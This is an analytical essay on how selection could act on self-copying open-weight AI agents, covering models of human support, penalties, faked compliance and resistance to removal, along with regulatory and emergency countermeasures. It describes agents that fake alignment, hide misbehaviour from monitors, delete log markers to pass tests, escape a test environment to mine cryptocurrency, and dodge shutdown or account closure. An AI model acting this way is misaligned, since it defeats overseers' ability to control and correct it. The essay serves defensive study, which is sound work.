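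Anyone can easily keep a locked copy of software by saving the old file. A bad fine-tune of an open-weight model uses some computing time, but the original stays available for another attempt. Some copies still have to keep changing while others preserve what already works. Hintze's populations that stopped mutating had in effect locked every copy, and they stopped improving. Harris's proof includes no estimate of how long convergence would take.

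Harris also shows that if an AI's fitness is the sum of its real ability and its skill at deceiving human evaluators, evolution favors both. He suggests rewarding performance on well-defined tasks instead of relying on human judgment. That would help against flattery, but automatic tests can also be faulty. One gave a perfect score to the Darwin Gödel Machine agent that deleted the markers in its log.

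### Yudkowsky's case that selection is weak

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and researcher on AI risk, argued in 2007 that people overestimate natural selection. *No Evolutions for Corporations or Nanodevices* responds to the claim that selection pressure always arises when resources are limited and competitors can pass on their characteristics. Yudkowsky asks how much pressure arises. Corporations compete, go bankrupt and create spin-offs, but a spin-off resembles its parent only loosely, so the effects of selection fade within a few generations. People design companies' complex features, and bankruptcy only removes some of what they designed.

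According to Yudkowsky, selection can build complex adaptations only if copying stays accurate over many generations, individuals differ substantially in their traits and in how much they reproduce, and those traits keep affecting reproduction. New individuals must also repeatedly replace a large share of the population.

Digital copying easily meets the requirement for accuracy. Yudkowsky cites an error rate of about one in 100 million DNA letters per generation, and computers copy files more accurately than that. He also mentions a proposal to encrypt the instructions of self-copying nanodevices so that a single changed bit would scramble everything, leaving no working mutants for selection to act on. Such encryption would do little to stop open-weight agents from evolving, since most changes to them are deliberate.

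Yudkowsky's argument that evolution is slow depends on how large the advantage is. In *Evolutions Are Stupid (But Work Anyway)*, he calculates that a gene with a 3 percent advantage needs about 768 generations to spread through a population of 100,000. The suited lineage in the renting example had a 44 percent advantage, so it needed only dozens of generations. Software advantages of that size are plausible. In Anthropic's experiments, notes from earlier copies nearly doubled small models' success rate at one task.

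Complex adaptations take longer still. If gene B helps only when gene A is present, B gains little until A is common, so the two have to spread one after the other. Yudkowsky contrasts this with a human programmer, who can design a mechanism with a hundred interdependent parts in an afternoon. In 2007 this contrast was a reason to expect little from evolving machines. Now that a coding agent can do the programmer's job, it is a reason to expect fast change, though more from design than from selection.

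*Deconfusing 'AI' and 'evolution'*, a 2025 essay, makes a similar reply. It argues that Yudkowsky considered only random mutations passed from parent to offspring, whereas software can rewrite itself and send working code to machines that already exist. It adds that no variant has a fixed advantage, because its effects depend on the surrounding code and on a changing world. These are good objections to applying the 768 generations to AI. The essay also predicts human extinction within at most a few hundred years of fully autonomous AI, but it doesn't calculate how fast such AI would evolve, so that timescale deserves little weight.

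Yudkowsky also proposed a limit on how much information selection can add. One bit rules out half the possibilities, so if 2 of every 16 offspring survive, selection adds at most 3 bits per generation. Worden's *A Speed Limit for Evolution* (2022) restates a related result from 1995, that selection pressure limits how fast a species can gain genetic information. In *Natural Selection's Speed Limit and Complexity Bound*, Yudkowsky tried to use such a limit to calculate how much meaningful DNA humans could have. A simulation he wrote to check the argument contradicted it, and he added a note advising readers not to cite the calculation.

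Even if the speed limit is correct, it applies only to what selection contributes. When someone makes eight fine-tuned versions of a model and keeps the best one, the choice adds at most 3 bits of information, while nearly everything useful in that version came from training.

A change of only a few bits can still be dangerous. A reader of *No Evolutions for Corporations or Nanodevices* described nanorobots that keep copying themselves until a separate switch stops them. If one mutant's offspring lacked a working switch, they could multiply without limit. Evolution would only have favored a variant with a broken part, which requires no complicated new design. In the same way, an agent that has all the abilities it needs to spread, and a single instruction not to, could lose that instruction. Yudkowsky's limits give little reason to doubt that selection could spread such a variant, even though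 they give good reason to doubt that selection alone would produce a capable agent.

His last requirement, many rounds of replacement, does apply to software. He argues that nanodevices that ate the Earth would run out of material after a few generations, and evolution would then nearly stop. Suppose a million copies of an agent, one of them better suited, have 3 million machines to fill. They would fill them in fewer than two doublings, long before the better-suited variant became common. After that, the pace of selection depends on how quickly copies are replaced. If a tenth are replaced each day, a generation takes about ten days, and the remaining 36 or so generations take about a year. Owners who delete copies without securing their machines would speed up replacement, so the better-suited variant would spread faster.

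## A model of AI lineages that depend on human support

People can affect which agents survive by deleting copies, or by giving servers, money and repairs only to agents that behave well. Lo and Zhao (2026), in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, ask when giving support this way would lead selection to favor agents that help people, even though helping uses resources that the agents could otherwise use to copy themselves.

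### Helping people as insurance

In each generation of the model, an aligned copy spends a fraction c of its resources on a service to people, while a self-directed copy spends everything on making more copies. In a normal generation, a self-directed copy leaves m copies and an aligned one leaves m(1 − c).

With probability p per generation, a failure hits all the copies at once, such as a flaw in their shared weights, a power shortage or a coordinated shutdown. Each copy then leaves h_A copies through its lineage's own ability to recover, plus h_H more if people restore it. People restore aligned copies with probability s and self-directed ones with probability 1 − s, so s measures how accurately they choose, and at s = 1/2 they are equally likely to restore either kind.

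A lineage passes on f, the share of its copies that help people. Its average growth rate per generation is

p × ln(h_A + (1 − s)h_H + f r h_H) + (1 − p) × ln(m(1 − f c)), where r = 2s − 1.

A larger f means more growth after failures and less in normal times. The growth rate is highest at

f* = p/c − (1 − p)(1 − s)/r − (1 − p)(h_A/h_H)/r,

where a result below 0 counts as 0 and one above 1 counts as 1. The first term is the value of helping as insurance. The second reflects self-directed copies that people restore by mistake, and the third reflects the lineage's ability to restore itself. Both reduce the value of the insurance.

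Suppose each generation has a 2 percent chance of a failure, helping people takes 10 percent of a copy's resources, people choose perfectly and the lineage can't restore itself. Then f* is 20 percent. A lineage with 20 percent aligned copies grows 2 percent less than one with none in each generation without a failure, but people restore a fifth of its copies after a failure. The lineage with no aligned copies dies out at the first failure, which comes after 50 generations on average. This holds even if the copies don't understand it or care about people.

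In the model, selection favors helping people only when people direct their support to the agents that help. Depending on people, which the writer Samuel Butler suggested in 1863 would lead machines to treat them kindly, isn't enough by itself. If helpful agents make people richer and people then build more servers for every agent, self-directed lineages benefit just as much without the burden of helping.

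### The two thresholds

If people provide only restoration, some alignment survives selection only while their accuracy exceeds

s_min = ((1 − p)c(1 + h_A/h_H) + p) / ((1 − p)c + 2p)

or, equivalently, while the lineage's ability to restore itself, relative to what people can do for it, stays below

h_max = r p / ((1 − p)c) − (1 − s).

With the same numbers as before (p = 0.02 and c = 0.10), alignment persists only if people choose correctly more than 85.5 percent of the time, even if the lineage can't restore itself at all. If people always choose correctly, alignment disappears once the lineage can restore itself about 20 percent as well as people can. If they choose correctly 95 percent of the time, it disappears at about 13 percent. So agents could lose the incentive to help long before they became independent of people.

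The limit falls much further if all the copies in a lineage act alike. A lineage is insured because some of its copies help while others multiply, which can't happen if every copy makes the same choice. Lo and Zhao derive a formula for this case in an appendix. With the same numbers, full alignment survives only if the lineage's ability to restore itself is below 0.6 percent of people's. Copies of one model with the same instructions could easily be this uniform.

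Rewards in normal times work far better than restoration. Suppose people also give each copy they favor extra resources worth a fraction B of its normal output. If r × B is at least c, selection favors lineages in which every copy helps, no matter how well they can restore themselves. With 95 percent accuracy, a reward of about 11 percent is enough when helping uses 10 percent of a copy's normal output. But because B is a fraction of that output, people would have to give larger rewards as agents found other ways to get resources.

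Some alignment may still not be enough. In the model's simplest version of human population growth, aligned copies raise growth and self-directed copies lower it. If one self-directed copy does as much harm as one aligned copy does good, people need at least half the copies to be aligned once AI becomes very abundant. Lo and Zhao tested 400,000 random combinations of values for lineages that couldn't restore themselves. Selection favored enough alignment in 2.4 percent of them, and in 36.4 percent with an added reward of B = 0.20. Lo and Zhao chose the ranges for illustration, so these figures aren't probabilities of survival, but the comparison suggests that steady rewards matter more than rescue after rare failures.

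### How support loses its effect

A lineage can invest in its own backups, which let it recover without people. One unit of resources spent on helping people yields r × h_H / c units of restoration. Once a unit spent on backups yields more than that, selection favors investing only in backups, and the lineage stops helping people. The change is abrupt because nothing in the model makes a mixture of the two worthwhile.

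Population growth can have the same effect without any new technology. If people can restore only a fixed number of copies, each copy gets less help as the population grows. Suppose people choose perfectly which lineages to help, and a lineage can restore itself 2 percent as well as they can restore it. After the population grows about tenfold, that ratio reaches 20 percent and alignment is no longer a net advantage. A population that doubles every three days would grow that much in ten days. If the lineage could not keep growing without human help, failures would eventually shrink it and make people's support valuable again. Some kinds of help also don't run out, since one software patch can repair any number of copies.

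The other danger is that people stop checking which agents deserve support. Checking takes effort, and if aligned agents benefit everybody, people who don't check benefit as much as those who do. Alignment is then what economists call a public good, and people tend to leave the work of providing such goods to others. In the example with a minimum accuracy of 85.5 percent, at least 71 percent of people would have to check perfectly if the rest chose at random. If checkers get some benefit that others don't, checking can persist, but only if more than a critical share of the population does it. Below that share, there is too little alignment to make checking worthwhile, so more people stop.

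Lo and Zhao treat checking as an inherited human trait, so it would spread or disappear over human generations. This is an odd choice, since a company can stop checking its agents within a day. But the free-rider problem doesn't depend on inheritance, and it would develop faster if people copied each other's habits.

### Penalties and faked compliance

People can also prevent agents from copying. In the model, a copy loses a fraction π of its offspring if evaluators judge it self-directed. Evaluators misjudge aligned and self-directed copies with the same probability, ε. Two further types avoid the penalty, but each gives up some fitness to do so. One looks aligned while remaining self-directed, and the other copies itself where people have no control.

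The table gives each type's growth per generation, relative to a self-directed copy without penalties. Helping reduces growth by 10 percent, faking by 15 percent, and escaping by 20 percent. Evaluators are wrong 10 percent of the time.

| Penalty | Self-directed | Aligned | Faking | Escaping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.910 | 0.891 | 0.850 | 0.800 |
| 30% | 0.730 | 0.873 | 0.850 | 0.800 |
| 90% | 0.190 | 0.819 | 0.850 | 0.800 |

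A 10 percent penalty is too weak to make helping worthwhile. At 30 percent, aligned copies grow fastest. At 90 percent, the fakers win because evaluators sometimes punish aligned copies by mistake but never punish a successful faker. Aligned copies win only if the penalty exceeds

c / (1 − 2ε + cε)

and is smaller than

(cost of faking or escaping, whichever is lower, − c) / (ε(1 − c)).

Here, penalties of about 12 to 56 percent work. If evaluators are wrong 30 percent of the time instead, the lower bound rises to 23 percent and the upper bound falls to 19 percent, so no penalty works. If faking help takes fewer resources than helping, no penalty works however accurate the evaluators are.

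This resembles what happened to Ofria's programs in Avida, which evolved to copy slowly only during tests. Lo and Zhao also cite an experiment by Baker and colleagues (2025), in which researchers penalized reasoning models for misbehavior visible in their written reasoning. Under strong pressure, the models hid the misbehavior instead of stopping it. In practice, the model implies that improving evaluation helps more than making penalties harsher, because a wider range of penalties works when evaluation makes fewer mistakes.

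Control also requires people who can manage without AI, since a threat to shut down agents is not credible if nobody can do their work. In another appendix, the available penalty shrinks as more people rely on AI, and selection among people favors such reliance when AI rarely fails. More reliable AI would therefore weaken control. In one example, too few people stay independent to enforce a useful penalty unless AI has at least a 12 percent chance of failing per human generation.

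### How fast alignment spreads and fades

When the penalties end, selection again depends on the support people still provide. Control may have made aligned variants common, but it has no lasting effect on which variants grow fastest. If people restore agents indiscriminately and helping reduces the number of copies an agent produces by 5 percent, the ratio of fully aligned to self-directed copies falls by about 5 percent each generation and by about 92 percent over 50 generations.

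Lo and Zhao expect a generation to last from three months to a year. At six months each, 50 generations would take 25 years. If agents could copy themselves and pass on changes every three days, 50 generations would take five months.

Alignment fades more slowly if people keep favoring helpful copies somewhat. Simulations in the appendix on the speed of selection began with 40 generations of penalties and rewards, which made self-directed variants rare. In the first 50 generations after the penalties and rewards ended, the average share of copies that helped stayed at 87 percent or more. That share would eventually settle at 20, 38 or 48 percent, depending on the costs and on how accurately people chose. Getting close to those values typically took 600 to 2,200 generations, or 300 to 1,100 years if a generation lasts six months and 5 to 18 years if it lasts three days. An inspection soon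 after the penalties and rewards ended would therefore make alignment look more lasting than it is.

Restoration alone would also spread alignment slowly. With p = 0.02, c = 0.10, 95 percent accuracy and no self-restoration, the best mix is about 15 percent aligned copies. A lineage with that mix has a growth advantage of only 0.011 per generation over a fully self-directed one. If it starts out one ten-thousandth as common, catching up takes more than 800 generations on average, or nearly seven years if each lasts three days. With generations that short, p = 0.02 requires a failure about every five months. People facing a fast-growing population would probably not have seven years.

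### When a learned respect for rules survives

In *Alignment by Socialization*, Brennan, Lo and Zhao (2026) study a related choice between completing a task and obeying a rule that conflicts with it. For example, an assistant might have to decide whether to send a document that its user urgently wants but that should stay private. As in the earlier renting example, only one of the two actions works in each generation, and only the copies that took it reproduce.

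If the environment rewards the task 80 percent of the time, a lineage grows fastest when 80 percent of its copies do the task and the rest obey the rule. A single copy would do better by always choosing the task, since it would succeed 80 percent of the time instead of 68. The mixture is best for the lineage only because the environment rewards the same choice for all the copies at any given time. If every owner judged their own copy separately, selection would favor always choosing the task.

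An agent can learn these proportions by counting. If a situation has come up n times and people rewarded the task k times, the share of copies that choose the task is

(α + k) / (α + β + n),

where α and β represent its starting tendencies. With both set to 1, after 100 occasions on which people never rewarded the task, only about 1 percent of copies still break the rule. Selection can produce the same pattern even if no copy learns anything. A population of lineages with fixed habits changes on average in exactly this way, provided that the habits vary suitably at the start.

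Brennan and colleagues then move the agent to a sandbox, a test environment that rewards only finished tasks. After 100 lessons in obeying the rule, it takes 100 contrary lessons before half the copies break it. The first violation typically comes after only 12, even if evaluators check just one copy each time. For n_H earlier lessons, the typical wait for a first violation is about √(2 × n_H × ln 2), so ten times as much training delays it only about threefold. The wait also shrinks as the number of copies grows. With 1,000 earlier lessons, it falls from 37 occasions for one copy to 4 for a hundred.

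Forgetting makes learned rules far less durable. If each new lesson moves the agent's behavior a tenth of the way toward the latest reward, seven contrary lessons are enough to undo any amount of earlier training. Small neural networks behaved similarly when they were trained to predict which action people would reward and then moved to the sandbox. A network that kept training on its whole history broke rules 12 percent of the time after 21 contrary lessons per situation, while networks that trained only on the newest example broke them more than 97 percent of the time after three or four.

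These networks received only two or three numbers as input, so they are weak evidence about language models. Still, people who fine-tune an open-weight model often have its weights but not the data used to train it to follow rules, so their fine-tuning is closer to the training of the networks that forgot.

A hard prohibition would avoid this problem in the model, because no experience can change it. But a lineage that never takes an action dies out the first time the environment rewards that action. For open-weight agents, the bigger difficulty is that anyone with the weights can try to remove the prohibition, as people have already removed refusals from thousands of models. Brennan and colleagues recommend that the people whose judgments an agent should follow keep deciding which of its copies reproduce, but once the weights are public, many other people make that decision too.

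### Who supports open-weight agents

The restoration model fits closed models best, because one company decides what to restore. OpenAI (2026) described such a case when it announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT. The company had withdrawn the model once before, but brought it back after some paying users said they needed more time to move their work to other models and preferred GPT-4o's style. The users' support was targeted, but it rewarded being liked as well as being useful, and neither is the same as benefiting people in general.

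Anyone can restore an open-weight agent by starting a saved copy. Owners will mostly restore agents that are useful to them and may not know how those agents affect anyone else. Some owners want harmful agents, as the operators who kept relaunching Mirai did. If such owners did most of the restoring, s would fall below 1/2, a case the model excludes. Helping people would then reduce a copy's growth both in normal times and after failures.

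Open-weight copies also don't all fail together. A patch might stop every copy that relies on the same software flaw, but a cloud provider that closes accounts affects only the copies on its own machines. If copies failed independently, insurance would have no value to a lineage, and selection would favor helping only if it gained more copies than it lost on average. With p = 0.02, c = 0.10, perfect accuracy, and each copy leaving one copy in normal times or after restoration, helping would gain 0.02 copies per generation and lose 0.098, so selection wouldn't favor it.

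Agents' dependence on people for servers and power gives people little influence over selection unless someone decides which agents get them. According to Bankless, Conway Cloud rents servers to automatons without requiring an account or human registration. If the service accepts money from any agent, an agent that swindles people can rent the same servers as an honest one.

Cloud and payment companies can make support selective more easily than individual owners can. There are fewer of them, they see many agents at once, and agents that rent machines need these companies every day, instead of only after rare failures. In the model's terms, the companies control the normal rewards, which favor alignment more strongly than restoration does. They have much less influence over agents that run on stolen devices or on their owners' computers.

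## Proposals to control copying, inheritance and selection

Cloud and payment companies control some of what agents need, but Müller, Steels and Szathmáry want controls on every part of the evolutionary process. Their PNAS abstract, reprinted by The Living Library, proposes restricting replication, treating model variants as genetic material, and changing selection pressures so that they no longer favor deception and loss of control. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research says in its announcement that human control over AI reproduction must be "absolute and complete". Nobody can fully control weights that are already public, so the value of these proposals depends on how much partial control can achieve.

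### Gates on copying

An earlier proposal, *Robot Evolution*, would allow evolving robots to reproduce only at one or a few centers equipped with 3D printers and assembly lines. The people in charge could count the robots, limit daily production, test new robots before release and halt evolution by shutting the centers down. The plan makes sense for robots because they can't easily build each other without a factory. It would be harder to apply to language models, because a copy needs only storage and a processor, which millions of people already own.

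A developer can still control copying by keeping the weights to itself. In *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) urge governments to better protect model weights from theft. According to The Brighter Side of News' *Evolvable AI could push technology into a new phase of evolution*, Müller and his co-authors also want licensing, staged releases and human approval before an AI system deploys or hosts itself. Once the weights are published, though, any owner of a copy can delete the few lines of scaffold code that require approval, and the only remaining control is access to machines.

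Cloud providers could check the identities of people who rent their servers. Unlike Conway Cloud, large providers usually require an account with a payment method, and they can suspend accounts that break their terms. In January 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed a rule that would make American cloud companies verify the identities of foreign customers. The AI Security Institute found in 2025 that leading models already handled cloud providers' interfaces well, so the quality of the check matters. An agent can fill in a form, but it would have more trouble producing a person who is legally responsible for the account. Even a strict check wouldn't stop someone who rents a server under their real name and then lets an agent run freely on it.

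Manufacturers can make household devices harder to take over. Since April 2024, British law has banned universal default passwords, the weakness Mirai used most, on new consumer devices that connect to the internet. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act requires manufacturers to supply security updates, but most of its duties apply only from December 2027. These laws hinder any self-copying program, whatever weights it carries. They do little to protect old devices, such as the machines running abandoned web server software that Censys counted in July.

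Both sides of the dispute support a ban on releasing self-replicating agents, which would regulate people instead of machines. The ban can't be enforced against an anonymous criminal, but it could make companies and hobbyists more careful. In the earlier example with 10,000 owners, if a ban cut each owner's chance of releasing an agent by 90 percent, the yearly chance of at least one release would fall from 63 percent to just under 10 percent.

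### Variants as genetic material

Müller and his co-authors propose reviewing fine-tunes, adapters and merged models and recording where they came from. Hosting sites are best placed to do this, but the records of parentage on Hugging Face depend on the uploader's honesty, so they are of little use when an uploader wants to hide a model's origins.

Hosting sites can also remove models. This doesn't delete copies on private machines, and an agent's memory files may never have been on a public site. But it makes a variant harder to find and install, and the Dolphin models spread in large part because they were convenient. Removal would therefore work better against a harmful variant that ordinary users download by accident than against one that a determined group wants to keep.

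Rana and Singh propose an audit based on these ideas, called an "evolvability risk assessment". The assessor would check a system for the five properties listed earlier, such as autonomous replication. Rana and Singh argue that existing frameworks, including the EU's AI Act and the risk framework of the US standards agency NIST, focus on things such as intended use, capability and human oversight, and are not enough on their own to identify when a system has become a population of lasting, modifiable agents that selection can act on.

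Developers of high-impact agents would keep lineage records covering instructions, memory, tools, adapters, merges, reward models and deployment settings. They could release a system only if it met certain conditions:

- Agents can't acquire cloud computing on their own or deploy themselves unsupervised.
- Each variant carries a digital signature that someone can revoke.
- Agents run in a sandbox, and an independent log records their riskier uses of tools.
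- Shutdown tests, specified in advance, confirm that agents still accept correction in unfamiliar conditions.

Rana and Singh call for measurable thresholds, but most of those they propose are prohibitions. They don't say, for instance, how many unauthorized successors per copy would be too many. The sandbox condition could also fail, because a system prone to deception might trick its testers into releasing it, as the blog post *Evolving AI* (2026) points out.

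Requiring a valid signature would be the most useful condition for open-weight agents, but only on machines that check for one. A signature depends on the exact contents of a file, so changing even one instruction invalidates the signature. A cloud company could refuse to run agents whose signatures were missing or revoked, and a variant that rewrote itself would lose access until someone approved the new version. But a cloud company often can't see what customers run on rented machines, and someone running an agent on their own computer can skip the check.

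### Denying money and machines

The third group of proposals would change which variants do best. Müller and his co-authors want routine testing to make deception a disadvantage, although penalties based on poor tests can favor agents that fake good behavior. Payment companies, banks and cryptocurrency exchanges could also freeze the accounts of harmful agents. Companies already close accounts for fraud, so they would need no new power, only a way to recognize which accounts an agent controls.

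Agents have at least two ways around an account closure. One is to use a company as a front. *AI-run companies could copy themselves to dodge the law* (Markovic, 2026) reports two researchers' warning that AI-run companies could hold corporate rights and clone themselves to escape accountability. If a bank closed one company's account, the clones could keep using theirs. The other is to earn money that no bank handles. Live Science mentions a study by scientists linked to Alibaba in which an experimental agent broke out of its test environment and mined cryptocurrency without permission. Such an agent would still need an exchange or a willing seller to turn its coins into computing power, and those businesses could refuse.

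Boudry proposes using domesticated AI to hunt feral AI. Security companies, which already use AI to find software flaws, are the obvious candidates to run the hunters. The hunters would have legitimate access to large data centers, while feral agents would have to use whatever machines they could get. Boudry thinks a rogue AI could threaten human existence only if it improved itself fast enough to win permanently before anyone responded, which he finds implausible.

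His proposal is the most promising answer to agents that change their methods, because the defenders can change theirs too. But a hunter that respects property can clean only machines whose owners let it in. Feral agents could still occupy neglected routers and cameras, where they would meet the least resistance.

### Laws and statements about self-replication

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, is the clearest binding law. Its preamble mentions self-copying models as a possible source of systemic risk, and developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk must assess and reduce it. This duty covers both open-weight and closed models. The Act presumes systemic risk when a model's training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. Most models small enough to run on household devices fall below that threshold, although the European Commission can still designate them as having systemic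 risk.

The EU's voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, tells developers to consider a model's ability to replicate itself when they look for systemic risks. Meta declined to sign it that year, but refusing to sign doesn't exempt a company from the AI Act. The rules can affect whether and how a developer publishes a model, but they can't make the developer retrieve copies afterwards, and they mostly don't cover someone who runs a modified copy as a hobby.

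International statements go further but are not binding. The Global Call for AI Red Lines, launched at the United Nations in September 2025, urged governments to agree on prohibitions by the end of 2026 and gave autonomous self-replication as an example of what to ban.

Several proposals in the United States and Britain address related dangers. Senator Bernie Sanders's bill would permanently ban artificial superintelligence and create a federal department to police the industry (Barrett, 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*). It has not become law. Lawmakers in Britain are seeking a similar ban (Perrigo, 2026, *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI*). Representative Ro Khanna planned a bill that would ban self-improving AI, with criminal penalties, until federal safeguards exist (Stan, 2026, *'Civilizational extinction risk'*).

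A ban on superintelligence would not cover the agents discussed here, which could spread without being smarter than people. A ban on self-improvement could cover agents that rewrite themselves, but it would miss those that spread as identical copies. Definitions can also be too broad. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) objects that, by the sponsors' own account, AI already in use has the traits that Sanders's bill would prohibit.

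The most relevant American proposal may be the *AI Threat Prevention Act*, which the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, published on December 4, 2026. It would require independent safety testing before dangerous systems are used or deployed, and would ban the worst ones. The institute notes that no federal law requires developers to evaluate risks before release. Open-weight models have to be tested before publication, because afterward no single party can control every copy.

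### If a population had already spread everywhere

*Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), a study for the research organization RAND, considers three extreme options that the United States might use quickly and alone. They are meant for a case in which a rogue AI has spread around the world and threatens humanity or the survival of the government.

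One proposal is to explode nuclear weapons in space so that the electromagnetic pulse destroys electronics on the ground. One explosion would produce a strong pulse over roughly 100,000 square kilometers, so covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150. A windowless building with metal siding would weaken the pulse tenfold, which might let many data centers survive while the power grid failed. Other nuclear powers could also mistake the operation for an attack on them.

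Shutting down the internet looks less destructive but may not be possible. Twelve organizations run the root servers of the system that translates website names into numerical addresses, and nine of them have headquarters in the United States. If all the root servers went down, most lookups would fail after about a day, but software could still use the numerical addresses directly. Physically cutting the network would mean disabling more than 1,000 exchange points, hundreds of undersea cables and many private links. A successful shutdown would stop the AI from spreading and coordinating, but saved weights would still be there when the network came back, and the people trying to remove the AI would also have to work without the internet.

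Vermeer's third option is to release other AI tools against the rogue AI. "Digital vermin" would copy themselves onto as many machines as possible and use up the computing power that the rogue AI needs. "Hunter/killer" AI would spread to delete the rogue AI. Vermeer considers these tools more likely to work than the other options, but highly speculative. A hunter/killer might need so much independence to succeed that people could no longer control it.

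Vermeer's proposal to use vermin seems especially unwise. The vermin would have to modify themselves to keep up with the rogue AI, so using them would deliberately create the ecosystem scenario. Vermeer would ideally give them a kill switch, but treats it as optional because the rogue AI might exploit it. If people tried to end the program, any variant whose switch had stopped working would outlast the rest. Boudry's hunters don't have this problem if security companies install them and they can't copy themselves.

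Vermeer concludes that existing tools are unlikely to be reliable, which makes prevention essential, and that governments should plan together before a crisis. The study leaves out local measures, such as cutting power to one data center, which would suit a small or early population much better. Identifying who was behind an attack also emerged as a key need in RAND's *Infinite Potential* exercises, in which participants acted as senior American officials responding to a global cyberattack by rogue agents.

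### Whether imperfect control breeds resistance

In a passage Boudry quotes, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry write that imperfect containment of an evolving organism "is bound to undermine its own efficiency" because it favors whatever escapes. Their main example is antibiotics. According to the National Academies, penicillin easily cured most staphylococcus infections in the mid-1940s, but antibiotics have since driven bacteria to evolve defenses against all but the newest drugs.

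As the warning says, incomplete control favors resistant variants, but one can take over only if it appears before the population is gone. People eradicated smallpox even though vaccination never reached everyone. The computer worm Conficker, which couldn't adapt, also kept shrinking under very incomplete control. The important quantity is the chance of evolutionary rescue, in which a resistant variant spreads in time to prevent extinction. A simple calculation can estimate this chance.

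Suppose 10,000 copies of an agent are running when defenders begin to remove them. Without removal, they would double every 4 days, so each copy produces new copies at a rate g of 0.173 per day. One new copy in 100,000 happens to be resistant, and a resistant copy has an even chance of founding a lasting lineage. If defenders remove ordinary copies at a rate d that is greater than g, the population shrinks, and

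chance of rescue = 1 − exp(−N × g/(d − g) × u × v),

where N is the number of copies at the start, u is the resistant share of new copies and v is the chance that a resistant copy founds a lasting lineage. The term N × g/(d − g) is the number of new copies that the population makes on its way to extinction. Each of them is another chance for resistance to appear.

At a removal rate of 0.2 per day, the population halves every 26 days and makes about 65,000 new copies before it disappears. The chance of rescue is about 28 percent. At 0.4 per day, it halves every 3 days and makes only about 7,600 new copies, and the chance of rescue falls to about 4 percent. Doubling the removal rate cuts the risk of rescue to about a seventh because it depends on how far removal exceeds growth.

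| Removal rate per day | 1,000 copies at the start | 10,000 copies | 100,000 copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 3% | 28% | 96% |
| 0.4 | 0.4% | 4% | 32% |
| 0.8 | 0.1% | 1.4% | 13% |

The table also shows that a two-week delay can turn a 28 percent risk into near certainty, because an unhindered population grows tenfold in about 13 days. The table doesn't account for resistant copies that may already exist when removal begins, which become more likely with delay. A population that has grown from one copy to 10,000 has about a 10 percent chance of containing at least one resistant copy, and at 100,000 copies the chance is 63 percent. Including these copies would raise the 4 percent figure to about 10 percent. Removing ordinary copies faster does not eliminate resistant copies that already exist.

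Biologists face the same problem of scale with engineered microbes. *Next generation biocontainment systems for engineered organisms* cites an American guideline that treats an escape rate below 1 in 100 million cells as acceptable, but warns that this may not be enough as people release more engineered microbes. If resistance among agents were that rare, the 28 percent risk would fall to about 1 in 3,000, but it would rise again as the population grew.

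### Why different measures work better together

Defenders can also divide the same effort between two unrelated measures. Suppose each removes copies at a rate of 0.2 per copy per day, and a copy needs a separate change to escape each one. If a copy escapes the first measure, its lineage still shrinks because the second removes copies faster than they multiply. The lineage has to produce a descendant resistant to both measures before it dies out. Starting again from 10,000 copies, none of them resistant, the chance of rescue is roughly 1 in 200,000, compared with 1 in 27 for a single measure that removes 0.4 per copy per day.

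The benefit of combining measures depends on how different they are. In a report on engineered organisms, the National Academies recommend combining safeguards with fundamentally different strengths and vulnerabilities. Closing payment accounts and checking cloud customers don't meet that standard, because an agent that moves to stolen devices escapes both. Customer checks would pair better with automatic security updates for household devices.

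Defenders should also apply the measures at the same time rather than alternate them. Cadotte proves that switching between two sets of rules can make a population grow even if each set alone would eliminate it. Suppose one measure wipes out copies on home devices but lets each copy on a rented server start two on home devices, and the other measure does the reverse. Either measure alone ends the population within two generations. But if defenders alternate them, and the copies start on rented servers under the first measure, the population doubles every generation because the new copies are always on the type of machine that the next measure doesn't clear.

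A further problem is that people can keep starting new populations from public weights. Harvard Gazette's *Containment buys time but…* (2006) reports a similar argument about bird flu. Researchers expected containment at the source to delay a pandemic but not prevent it, because the virus would probably enter the human population more than once. Suppose people launch 100 new copies a day in the earlier example. At a removal rate of 0.2, the population settles at about 3,700 copies instead of disappearing, and a lasting resistant lineage arises about once every ten months. At 0.4, it settles at about 440 copies, and a lasting resistant lineage arises about once every seven years. Heavy removal still delays resistance considerably, but it has to continue for as long as people keep launching copies.

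### When agents design their own resistance

So far, resistance has arisen by chance during copying. An agent might instead work out why its copies keep disappearing and change its tools. Open Forum describes a suggestion from the PNAS paper that a language model could predict which functions it needs to survive, then find code that provides them. If this made one new copy in 1,000 resistant, a single measure that removed agents at a rate of 0.4 per day would leave a 98 percent chance of rescue. Two independent measures with the same combined rate would still limit that chance to about 5 percent, provided that agents had to find a way around each one separately. An agent that understood both measures might get around them at the same time.

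Designed resistance can also arise and spread without new copies, because an agent can update itself while it runs and send the update to others. This is closer to what Lo and Zhao call agent-directed evolution than to antibiotic resistance, so slowing reproduction would help less and cutting communication between copies would help more.

Defenders can make it harder for agents to learn from the deletion of other copies. A deleted copy can't report what happened to it, so the remaining copies have to infer the cause from its disappearance. A cloud company gives them less information if it closes an account without explaining how it recognized the agent, but honest customers whose accounts are closed would then get no explanation either.

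Even when people have no control over the design of agents, as in Harris's model, they keep some control over the machines that agents run on. With open weights, each machine's owner has that control. An agent may be able to disguise its code in minutes, but it still needs a processor, memory and electricity. Measures that deny it those things should therefore stay effective longer than measures that only recognize particular versions of its code.
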